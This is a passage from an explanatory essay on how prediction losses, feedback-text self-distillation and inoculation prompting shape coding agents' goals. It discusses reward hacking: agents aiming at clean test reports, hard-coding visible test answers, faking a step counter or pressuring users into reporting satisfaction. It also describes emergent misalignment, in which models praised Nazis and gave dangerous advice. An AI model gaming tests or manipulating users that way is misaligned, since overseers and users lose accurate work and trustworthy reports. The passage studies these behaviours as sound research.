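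Trying a wider range of settings for the same command is a difference in method, because an agent that tries a different memory size is still trying to start the virtual machine.

### Orthogonal gradients in shared weights

Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two parts of the loss during imitation training. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which a loss changes fastest. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

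In the untrained models, the action and observation gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.83, so an update that made a model better at imitating actions would also have made it better at predicting observations. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the similarity fell to a level indistinguishable from noise and stayed there. When the loss included only actions, the observation gradient grew to about 41 times the size of the action gradient, because the model had fitted the actions but not the observations. With both in the loss, the ratio stayed near 0.5. The action-only model ended up worse at predicting terminal output than the model it started from.

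The last result may look odd, since orthogonal updates shouldn't interfere with each other. A short calculation shows how both can hold. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the action gradient $g_{\text{act}}$, the observation loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{obs}}\cdot g_{\text{act}} = -\eta\, r\, c\,\lVert g_{\text{act}}\rVert^2$$

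where $c$ is the cosine and $r$ is the ratio of the gradients' sizes. The action loss falls by $\eta\lVert g_{\text{act}}\rVert^2$. If $r$ is 41 and $c$ is $-0.01$, the observation loss rises by 0.41 for each unit by which the action loss falls. A cosine very close to zero can therefore hide steady damage when one gradient is much larger than the other. The damage may also come from effects that this approximation leaves out.

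The experiment separated observation tokens from action tokens, but action tokens depend on knowledge as well as goals. The decision to open dates.py, for example, reflects a belief about where the fault lies and a wish to have it repaired, and both would contribute to the action gradient. The finding therefore does not show that knowledge and goals occupy separate parts of the network, with observations shaping one and rewards the other.

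Orthogonal updates can also change the same weights. In a network with two weights, the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, yet a step in either direction changes both weights. In a network with billions of weights, two random directions are almost always close to orthogonal, with a typical cosine of around 0.00002 for 4 billion weights. So a cosine near zero is roughly what one would expect from two unrelated updates, and the initial 0.83 is more surprising. Perhaps the model was at first learning what these transcripts look like from both kinds of token.

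The rest of the study is evidence against a clean separation, because predicting observations changed how the model acted. By step 100, long after the gradients had become orthogonal, the versions with and without observation training already differed in the entropy of their actions.

To test whether an agent's knowledge and goals are separable, researchers would need to compare the gradients from training each. They could get the first by teaching the century rule to an agent whose goal stays fixed, and the second by taking an agent that already knows the rule and rewarding it for following the rule when a visible test contradicts it. Orthogonal gradients would show only that, at that point in training, a small update to the agent's knowledge needn't change its goals, or vice versa.

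### Prediction during reinforcement learning

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) added the prediction loss to reinforcement learning itself. Its agents worked on 8,770 terminal tasks with up to 16 turns each and received a reward of 1 if the final tests passed. Qwen3-8B often succeeded in fewer than 15% of its attempts, so GRPO had little to learn from. The prediction loss had a weight of 0.05 and used the agent's own episodes, including the failures.

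On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 2.70% of attempts (12 of 445) after GRPO alone and 5.17% (23) with the added loss. For Qwen3-14B, the scores were 5.17% (23) and 10.79% (48). A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, scored almost the same with both methods, at 7.64% and 7.87%. On 100 held-out tasks like the training ones, all three models scored about 5 to 10 percentage points higher with the added loss.

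The added loss also made the models better at predicting terminal output, which the team tested on episodes recorded by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. On the tasks most like the training ones, the loss cut Qwen3-14B's average error per token from 0.24 to 0.07. GRPO alone hardly changed the error, even though it raised the model's success rate on those tasks from 35% to 60%. Evidently, an agent can get much better at a set of tasks without getting measurably better at predicting terminal output.

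The weight on the prediction loss had to be small. At 0.1, performance stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into episodes whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task. The loss adjusts the prediction that follows an action, but it doesn't directly reward the action for making that prediction easy. The collapse may be a side effect of large prediction updates to the parameters that choose actions, rather than a sign that the agents had acquired a goal of making their surroundings predictable, though the team didn't test what the collapsed agents would do elsewhere.

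In another experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues removed the reward. They trained their strongest 8B model for up to 100 more steps to predict the output of its own commands. On one set of Python tasks, its success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points from about 11%. It rose by 5.2 points on a second set of unfamiliar tasks and fell by 3.9 on a third. For all three sets, the team discarded episodes with malformed commands, so the training still involved some judgment about the agent's conduct. The figures are also the best that each run reached, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

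No grader scored the agent during this stage, yet its choices changed. The simplest explanation is that it got better at something it was already trying to do. Earlier reinforcement learning had rewarded passing tests, and understanding error messages better helps with that. But without reward, nothing in this stage kept the agent's goals from changing. If the updates had made it care less about the user's instructions on matters the tests didn't cover, the success rate wouldn't have shown it.

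### Which observations are worth predicting

Training an agent to predict every observation wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the product names and identification numbers a shopping site returns. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents PaW, a method designed around this problem. PaW applies the prediction loss only to the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain what to do. It also replaces the usual loss on a token, $-\log p$, with $1-p$, and ignores tokens whose probability already exceeds 0.2. For a token that the model gave a probability of 1%, the gradient on the token's logit has a magnitude of 0.99 under the usual loss and about 0.01 under the replacement.

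The weight of the prediction loss depends on how well the agent is doing. For a group $g$ of attempts at the same task, it is

$$\lambda_g = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar R_g}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\bar R_g$ is the group's average reward and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group in which two of eight attempts succeed gets a weight of 0.75, and a group in which all succeed gets zero. Prediction therefore dominates where the reward has least to offer.

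Lu and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a 1.5-billion-weight model and GRPO, the method raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% on the chores and from 60.6% to 68.6% on shopping, averaged over three training runs. With a 7-billion-weight model, the gains were 3 and 4 points. Gains on question answering with a search engine were about 1 point. The largest gain was on the shopping site with Llama3.2-3B, an open model from Meta. It rarely earned any reward under GRPO alone and finished at 4.0%, but reached 62.2% with the prediction loss.

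The controls in this study are more informative than the controls used before GRPO in the ActObs experiment, because they cover the full course of reinforcement learning. When the researchers shuffled the action-observation pairs, success was 72.2% on the chores and 61.2% on shopping. With random tokens as targets, it was 69.8% and 60.8%. Both controls scored close to plain GRPO, so most of the gain depended on learning what each action does. The usual loss made the agent worse than plain GRPO on both tasks. Lu and colleagues note that their tasks are fairly simple and leave software engineering for later work.

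Two later methods use the agent's choices or its success to determine what it learns about the world. *Model What Matters*, from October 2026, uses the agent's subsequent responses to select which parts of an observation it should learn to predict. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a separate model to predict the consequences of candidate actions, and a critic to value each predicted change by its effect on success. In such methods, what the agent does also affects what it comes to know, so an agent that cares only about visible tests might learn a lot about test reports and little about the calendar.

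ActObs, ECHO and PaW all measured success. ActObs also measured entropy and how far the policy moved, and ECHO also measured prediction error. None of these measures would distinguish an agent whose goal is a correct program from one whose goal is passing tests. But Zhang and colleagues already have pairs of models that saw the same demonstrations, trained on the same reinforcement learning tasks and differed in whether they had to predict observations. Those pairs could serve as the two copies in a test of goals, with tasks like the leap-year repair.

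### Competence at long tasks requires a world model

Prediction training directly improves an agent's world model. But Richens and colleagues proved that any agent competent enough at a wide range of long tasks must have a world model, however it was trained.

The proof shows how to recover an agent's knowledge by having it choose between bets. Suppose a test fails at random with some fixed probability, and an experimenter wants to know whether the agent has learned it. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If the agent presses A, it succeeds if the test fails at most $k$ times in the next ten runs. If it presses B, it succeeds if the test fails more than $k$ times. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two failures is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a competent agent presses B when $k$ is 2 and A when $k$ is 3. By trying every $k$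 and finding where the choice switches, the experimenter learns that the agent expects about three failures in ten.

For an environment that the agent can see completely, the theorem limits the error of the recovered probability $\hat P$ of any transition:

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability, $n$ is the greatest number of subgoals the agent can be asked to achieve in sequence, and $\delta$ is a number such that the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $P=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.23 for ten subgoals and 0.02 for a thousand. Competence at longer goals therefore requires a more accurate model. If an agent is competent only at goals about the next state, its choices needn't reveal anything about the probabilities.

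Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem is consistent with the ECHO result, where GRPO raised success without improving prediction. It applies only to agents that are competent at many different goals, and the agents trained with GRPO still failed most of the harder tasks. The prediction error on terminal output also includes errors on many details that no task depends on.

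The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, a thousand subgoals and $\delta=0.1$, the permitted error is about 0.0015, more than the probability itself. An agent can be very competent by this standard and still treat the event as impossible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines which transitions can be determined from an agent's behaviour. The theorem also establishes only that the policy contains information about transitions, not that the agent uses it to plan.

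The choice between A and B reveals the agent's belief only because the experimenter supplied its goal. An agent that liked pressing B for its own sake would seem to expect a test that always fails. So the theorem can't explain which goal an agent would adopt from its training. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective. For the same reason, having one is little evidence of which objective the agent has.

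*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments the agent sees only in part, if $\delta$ is below one half. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomize. The extension to partly seen environments brings the result closer to the situation of a coding agent, which never sees the whole program.

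Under the extension, an agent in an environment where every state looks the same can meet the theorem's standard by making a well-informed first choice and then moving at random. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has, because the goals are about the environment's real states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing how the environment works. For example, knowledge of the hidden states would not help it if they all looked the same.

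The two agents behind the leap-year patch differ in a similar way. Whether a program is correct for February 2100 is a fact about the program, while a report with no failures is an observation. An agent that wants clean reports still has to know a lot about programs to get them, but it doesn't need to model facts that will never show up in a report.

### Goals that refer to learned concepts

Most of what people want concerns things they can't directly observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are things a person's world model infers from the senses, such as trees and other people's happiness. For example, someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily. That wish is about the friend rather than any future news of the friend, which may never come.

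This makes it hard to state what an AI should learn. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, but not when the pictures leave out the killings. The AI may then conclude that people prefer that atrocities stay out of the news. The rankings reflect the person's estimate of each world, but the person cares about the world itself. Asking people to rank actions instead would help only if they could predict what the actions would do. Someone from before modern science might have no concept of genetic engineering, let alone an opinion of it.

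A concept may also refer to something that doesn't exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Other concepts are safer, because they capture patterns that help with prediction. An alien with a very different world model could still notice that it can learn about one tree by examining another.

Observations can affect goals through these concepts. An agent that represents only the text of test reports can't aim at the state of the program. Shrivastava and colleagues describe terminal output as an incomplete picture of the machine's state, so a model that predicts the output well has to keep track of things the output doesn't show, such as which files a command created. Prediction training may therefore give an agent a concept of the program as separate from its reports, which would make a goal about the program possible. None of the experiments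 above looked for this, and having the concept would not make the agent care about the program.

Learning can also make an agent's existing goal unclear. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from a classical to a quantum model of physics, the new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, and the goal is no longer well defined. The agent has to translate the goal into the terms of the new model before it can act on it.

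He works through a small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and wants to stand in the last one on the right. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new cell $s$ a probability of corresponding to each old cell $s_0$, so that the two models agree as closely as possible about movements and sights. The value of a new cell is then

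$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s_0}\phi(s_0\mid s)\,U_0(s_0)$$

where $U_0$ gives the values of the old cells. The right end maps to the right end, so the agent still wants to stand there.

Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third cell of the four. Under his map, the fourth of the five new cells gets a value of 1 and the middle cell gets about 0.5, so the agent now heads for the fourth cell. The map preserves the distance from the right end, but someone who had meant "the third cell from the left" would say that the agent has gone to the wrong place. While the agent believed there were four cells, "third from the left" and "second from the right" described the same cell, so nobody had reason to choose between them. A purely factual discovery about the corridor made the agent's goal ambiguous. His program also found several maps that it couldn't improve by small changes, and he used the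 best of ten runs, so a different search might have translated the goal differently.

The coding agent could face the same problem. Early in training, it may have a single concept of a correct date, which covers both the real calendar and the client's contracts, because the two have always agreed. After reading enough contracts, it learns that some clients count every fourth year as a leap year, including 2100, which is not a leap year in the real calendar. For February 2100, a goal of producing correct dates must now mean following either the calendar or the contracts. The agent's new knowledge has changed what it can aim at, and may change what it does, even though no reward has favoured either meaning.

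An agent could avoid such crises by having goals only about its own observations, since the set of possible observations stays the same when its model changes. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because people build agents to change the world, and the signals an agent receives are only a proxy for those changes. An agent that wants a report with no failures does not need to know what a correct date is, so learning more about dates does not improve its goal.

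A similar ambiguity complicates the hope that a goal pointing to the world model will improve as the model does. Critics accept that a better model makes a better goal possible, but reply that somebody still has to connect the goal to the right concept among many similar ones. For example, what the client wants is close to what the client will approve, and the two agree in almost every episode. Better prediction would help the agent distinguish them, because an agent that does can more easily foresee a client's later complaint. The agent could still pursue either one after learning the difference.

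An experiment could test for such an effect by creating the ambiguity deliberately. Researchers would train an agent to handle dates only in cases where the calendar and the contracts agree, then teach it how the two differ by having it predict contract texts and client emails, with no reward attached. If its choices for February 2100 shifted, prediction alone would have changed its behavior. To learn whether its goal had also changed, the researchers would need to check whether the shift carried over to other clients and other kinds of conflict, and whether it survived once the agent was told plainly what each client's contract says.

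## Turning feedback text into a training signal

A coding agent can use a client's email complaining about a payment date to repair the date function. With a prediction loss, it can also learn to expect such emails. Neither directly trains it to write the function correctly next time, before anyone complains. Several methods from 2026 do train it this way, using the text of the feedback to adjust the agent's choices. This is the most direct way an observation can act on an agent, so it is a natural place to look for observations that shape goals.

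### One line of code, read twice

In self-distillation, a model learns to match what it would have done with extra information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use the environment's feedback as the extra information, in a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model answers a question, and the environment returns text, such as a runtime error. The training program then gives the same model both the question and the feedback, and computes how probable each token of the original answer now is. It adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the feedback move towards its probabilities with it.

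In their example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its answer contained this line:

`return list(range(1, n + 1))`

Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the line returns every number up to and including n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigned a much lower probability to the part that adds 1 and about the same probability as before to the rest.

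The loss adds up these differences over the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{stopgrad}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Hübotter and colleagues call the model without the feedback the student and the model with it the self-teacher. The stopgrad operator holds the teacher fixed during each update. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore feedback.

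Suppose the student has written "n" and gives a probability of 0.9 to a plus sign and 0.1 to a closing bracket next, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that position is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$. Each token's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is −2.2 for the plus sign and +2.2 for the bracket. The bracket gets credit even though the model never wrote it, whereas GRPO gives uniform credit only to the tokens that the model wrote.

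A prediction loss trains the model to expect the message, while self-distillation trains it to act more as it would have if it had already seen the message. In the leap-year episode, self-distillation on the failed test would make the agent less likely to edit schedule.py first when it meets a similar bug. A critic can also assign credit to single steps, but it has to learn from past rewards, while the self-teacher relies on what the model already understands about the message.

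### The standard behind the correction

The example also shows that feedback can change which answer counts as good. The original line was a correct answer to the question, since "all numbers from 1 to n" normally includes n, so the feedback didn't correct a false belief about Python. Training carries the change over to cases where the model sees the question without the feedback.

The loss has no term that marks errors as bad. If a model would write exactly the same code after reading an error message, its loss would be zero and it would learn nothing. The method therefore works only if the model already responds to errors by trying to fix them.

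That tendency probably comes in part from human writing, where people who post an error message usually want to get rid of it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains why learning from text can have this effect in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). When a language model learns to predict that the next letter is "a", it also becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context. The model therefore tends to do what it has observed people doing. Byrnes contrasts this with a person without social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some.

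Instruction training, which teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, also seems to matter. When Li and colleagues applied SDPO to a base model, which hasn't had this training, its performance fell to nearly zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO worked better. They suggest that a model that can't yet follow instructions can't use the feedback properly, so the teacher's probabilities become a poor target.

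The teacher's prompt also supplies part of the standard for a good answer. Hübotter and colleagues introduce the error text to the teacher as feedback on an "unsuccessful earlier attempt" and end with an instruction to solve the original question correctly. If another attempt has passed the tests, the prompt presents it as a correct solution. The tests therefore still determine which attempts count as failures and which ones the model should learn from, even though no reward appears in the loss. On science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score, the team used the model's successful attempts as feedback for its failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

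### Gains in coding, and their limits

The main test of SDPO with error messages used 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. During training, the feedback came from a random half of the tests, and the final score used all of them. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with about a quarter as many attempts.

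Both the text and the verdict on each attempt helped. At an earlier point in training, error messages alone produced 39.9%, successful attempts alone 42.6%, and the two together 48.3%. The text still helped when the researchers averaged credit over the whole answer, which removed the advantage of judging each token separately.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap on the same benchmark, with 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. They also found that SDPO's signal became less able to distinguish correct from incorrect answers as training went on. To fix this, they also trained the teacher to favour answers that passed over answers that failed when it can see the feedback, which raised the score to 49.6%. The model then learns from reward how to read feedback, and from feedback how to answer. On hard mathematics SDPO collapsed, and even the improved method did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and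 colleagues found that SDPO helped larger models more, and that it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

The strongest evidence that a feedback message can do something a pass-or-fail reward can't comes from nine very hard problems. The original model had less than a 3% chance of solving each one even once in 64 attempts. GRPO would learn nothing before the first success, but SDPO updated the model after every batch of failures. SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases within 2,750 attempts, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the unchanged model. A model that kept the feedback in its context without changing its weights succeeded in 35.6%, perhaps because its context filled up after about a thousand attempts. The model had solved almost none of these problems after reading only one message, so SDPO's many small corrections together achieved more than a single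 reading could.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge criticizes the model's first answer, the model revises it, and training makes the revision more probable as a reply to the original question. Training still uses the final reward, giving the revision a credit of $R(y_1)-b$, where $y_1$ is the revised answer and $b$ is the average reward of the first answers. If one of four first answers is correct and all four revisions are, each revision gets a credit of 0.75. Comparing the revisions with one another instead would give each a credit of zero.

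They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange. The model got better at revising, but its first answers hardly improved, so learning to use feedback in context was not the same as learning what the feedback contained. Self-distillation and a second method, which trained the model to predict the criticism, both improved first answers on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. In creative writing, there is no test for which answer is best, so the model also learns the critic's taste.

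*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) found no benefit from feedback when adapting GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, to five programming tasks for graphics chips. With self-distillation, 26.3% of programs worked and ran faster than a reference version when training used feedback on errors and speed, compared with 30.4% when it used the prompt alone. Scores varied a lot between the three training runs, but the version with feedback was 3 to 5 percentage points worse in every one.

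Barnes suggests that feedback adds little when the environment already returns a detailed numerical reward, here the measured speed. That doesn't quite explain the result, since both versions replaced the numerical reward with the self-teacher's probabilities. He also suggests that a model this large may already know what it could learn from the error reports. The kind of feedback may matter too. By the end of the model's earlier training, 98.4% of its programs worked, so few errors remained to report, and a running time shows that a program is slow but not why. Samples from the unadapted model scored 39.8%, so both versions probably made the model worse.

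### A better teacher can make a worse student

Moving the student towards the teacher can lower the student's reward, even when feedback clearly helps the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves this for SDPO's loss using a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

Suppose an agent can fix a fault completely, fix it partly, or leave it alone. The table shows how often the student and the teacher choose each option, and how one small update changes the student under SDPO's loss and under the loss Agrawal and colleagues propose instead.

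| | Full repair (reward 1) | Partial repair (reward 0.5) | No repair (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 70% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 79% | 1% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Student after SDPO's update | 8.6% | 59.6% | 31.8% | 0.38 |
| Student after the proposed update | 12.4% | 63.1% | 24.5% | 0.44 |

SDPO's update makes the student leave the fault unrepaired more often, even though the teacher is twice as good as the student and leaves it unrepaired less often. This happens because the update depends on ratios of probabilities. The student chooses the partial repair 70 times as often as the teacher does, so the update cuts that option sharply. The lost probability goes to the other two options, and the student was already choosing "no repair" five times as often as the full repair.

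Agrawal and colleagues replace the loss with a forward cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\pi_\theta(a)$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. A small step on this loss moves each of the student's probabilities a fixed fraction of the way towards the teacher's (a tenth in the table). If the teacher gets more reward on average than the student, the step raises the student's average reward. The proof assumes a small idealized step, a fixed set of situations, and a student that can represent the change.

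They also found a weakness that could matter more in long episodes. SDPO compares the student and the teacher one token at a time, so it doesn't penalize an early choice for leading to situations where the two later disagree. In a two-step problem built to show this, SDPO's update stayed at an average reward of 1/3, while an update that traced later disagreements back to the first step reached 2/5. Their method, DistIL, includes this correction. It scored 48.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO, and averaged 76.1% on four sets of science questions, against 73.0% for SDPO.

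The guarantee holds for any reward on which the teacher outperforms the student. If reading a wrong test makes the teacher better at passing that test, the method will reliably make the student better at passing it too. None of this work has shown what happens over hundreds of steps, and Hübotter and colleagues leave long agent episodes to future research.

### Observations paid as reward

Developers can also compute a reward directly from observations. Curiosity rewards are an early case, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explored in the early 1990s. In a simple version, the agent earns more when it fails to predict what it sees:

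$$r_t=-\log\hat P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

A curiosity reward is the model's prediction error, the same quantity that prediction training tries to reduce. As training improves the model's predictions, the agent explores by seeking situations the model still predicts badly. The reward can fail when something is unpredictable for no useful reason. An agent might stop in front of a television showing random static because it can never learn to predict the next picture, and a coding agent might similarly run commands that print random numbers. Rewarding improvement in prediction instead avoids this problem, since static never becomes more predictable. A curiosity reward is also not potential-based in general, so it can change which behaviour is best.

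In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose more broadly that agents should learn mainly from measurable results in the world, such as costs, exam scores and health data. People can provide some of these signals. In a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a user reports whether a cake was tasty or how tired they are after exercise. A neural network would turn such signals into a reward that suits the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and it would adjust the combination over time based on the user's reported satisfaction.

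Byrnes argues that a capable agent could exploit any such reward. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting higher satisfaction.

An example shows why adjusting the combination may not help. Suppose the daily reward is half the number of steps divided by 10,000, plus half the hours of sleep divided by 8. A day with 8,000 real steps and 7 hours of sleep earns about 0.84. With the counter on a shaker showing 30,000 steps, a day with the same sleep earns about 1.94. The user complains, and the network reduces the weight on steps from 0.5 to 0.1. Shaking now earns 0.3 and real walking only 0.08. Shaking earns more than walking at any positive weight, because the reward counts both as steps. The network would need another signal, such as the user's location,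 and the agent might be able to fake that too. Byrnes compares the set of possible combinations to a "100-dimensional snake pit", where choosing flexibly doesn't help because every option is bad.

Byrnes's argument rests on thought experiments about future agents much more capable than current ones, and it doesn't show that an agent would come to want the faked signal. He notes that an agent's learned preferences can differ from its reward, as when people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. An agent that never shook a step counter in training would have received no reward for doing so. But he regards the mismatch between preferences and reward as a separate danger, since developers then can't predict from the reward what the agent will want.

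In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects such failures to return in future systems because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. Feedback text has an advantage here because a language model can interpret a complaint like "the steps were fake", which a formula for steps and sleep can't represent. The advantage lasts only as long as the model interprets complaints roughly as people mean them, and self-distillation changes the weights it uses to interpret them.

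### Following the client or following the messages

Feedback text can distinguish between agents that earn the same reward. Suppose both agents behind the leap-year patch pass all 42 tests, and a reviewer then writes that 2100 is not a leap year. Their rewards are equal, but self-distillation on the comment could make both more likely to add the century rule next time. SDPO as Hübotter and colleagues ran it would not use the comment, because it presents an attempt that passed the tests as a correct solution and leaves out any other feedback on it. A developer would have to change the prompt to include the comment.

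An incorrect message can have the same effect. If an agent adds the century rule and a faulty test reports an expected payment on 29 February 2100, the prompt labels the agent's attempt unsuccessful. An agent that takes test reports as authoritative will move towards the wrong rule. One that knows the calendar and suspects the test may barely move, unless another attempt passed the test and the prompt therefore presents that attempt as correct. So the message's effect depends on how the agent already treats its source.

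Training on feedback text probably makes an agent's conduct more specific on whatever the feedback covers and more dependent on whoever writes it. An agent that aims to satisfy the client and one that aims to satisfy the reviewer would both learn the century rule from the comment, and more comments from the same reviewer would not distinguish the two.

The published tests measure ability, not goals. Hübotter and colleagues tested their models on following format instructions, general knowledge and creative writing, and found that SDPO damaged these abilities slightly less than GRPO did. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) mentions research in which self-distillation made models express less uncertainty and perform worse outside the subject they had trained on. An agent that no longer expresses doubt about a test might also be less likely to question a wrong one, though nobody seems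 to have checked.

A test of goals would need feedback from two sources that agree throughout training and disagree afterwards. Researchers could train one copy of a model on messages from automated tests and another on messages from clients, using the same tasks, with both kinds of message always calling for the same changes. They would then give both copies tasks where a test and a client's request conflict. If each copy followed the source it had learned from, they could tell it that the source was out of date or mistaken. A copy that still followed the source would probably have learned more than a belief that the source was reliable.

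## How the context of training changes the motive that is learned

Researchers have already run a simpler version of that test. They train copies of a model on the same conduct, change only the text that the copies read beforehand, and compare how the copies behave on unrelated tasks. If unscored text could change only an agent's beliefs about its surroundings, the copies should behave alike on those tasks. In most of these experiments the copies behaved differently, although it is harder to say what the text had changed.

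### The same answers after different requests

The experiments grew out of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training OpenAI models on recorded answers to programming requests. The answers contained security holes that the users hadn't asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

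Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code after requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as showing vulnerable examples to students. Those models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Both sets of models were trained to produce identical code, so the stated reason could affect training only as context, as an observation does.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this effect into a method. Developers put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait in front of each training example, and leave it out when they use the model. In one test, the team trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model answered other questions that way too. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still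 often used capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three training datasets, including the insecure code, though the models still learned to write insecure code.

The instruction worked only if it described the trait. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string.

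Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking. They trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. When tested without the instruction, a copy whose training prompts had asked for such code hacked less than a copy trained on ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse. In four of five cases, the more strongly an instruction elicited the bad behavior before training, the better it prevented the model from learning that behavior, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

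The method can be brittle. One instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution were correct, and replacing the word "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. Anthropic also warns that the correlation is noisy and that more passes through the training data sometimes weaken the effect.

### What the instruction leaves to learn

The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the bad conduct unsurprising, so training has less to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

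$$A(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x, C_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $C_s$ is a context that includes the instruction, and $C_0$ is a neutral context. A high score means the instruction alone already makes the answer likely.

A small invented model shows what follows. Let $p$ be the probability that a coding agent hard-codes a test's expected output, and suppose that

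$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c$$

where $b$ is a general tendency and $c$ is a tendency that counts only when a particular text is in the prompt. Before training, the agent hard-codes 1% of the time, or 60% of the time when an instruction asks it to. Training on hard-coded solutions continues until the figure is 99%.

Without any added text, $b$ has to rise by 9.2, from −4.6 to 4.6. With the instruction, the sum of $b$ and the instruction's term starts at 0.4 and has to rise by 4.2. If training divides that rise equally between the two terms, $b$ ends at −2.5, and the agent hard-codes about 8% of the time once the instruction is removed. With a meaningless string in every training prompt, the sum still has to rise by the full 9.2, although the string's term also accounts for half of the rise.

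| Text in every training prompt | Hard-codes with that text, before training | Hard-codes with that text, after training | Hard-codes without it, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% | 99% |
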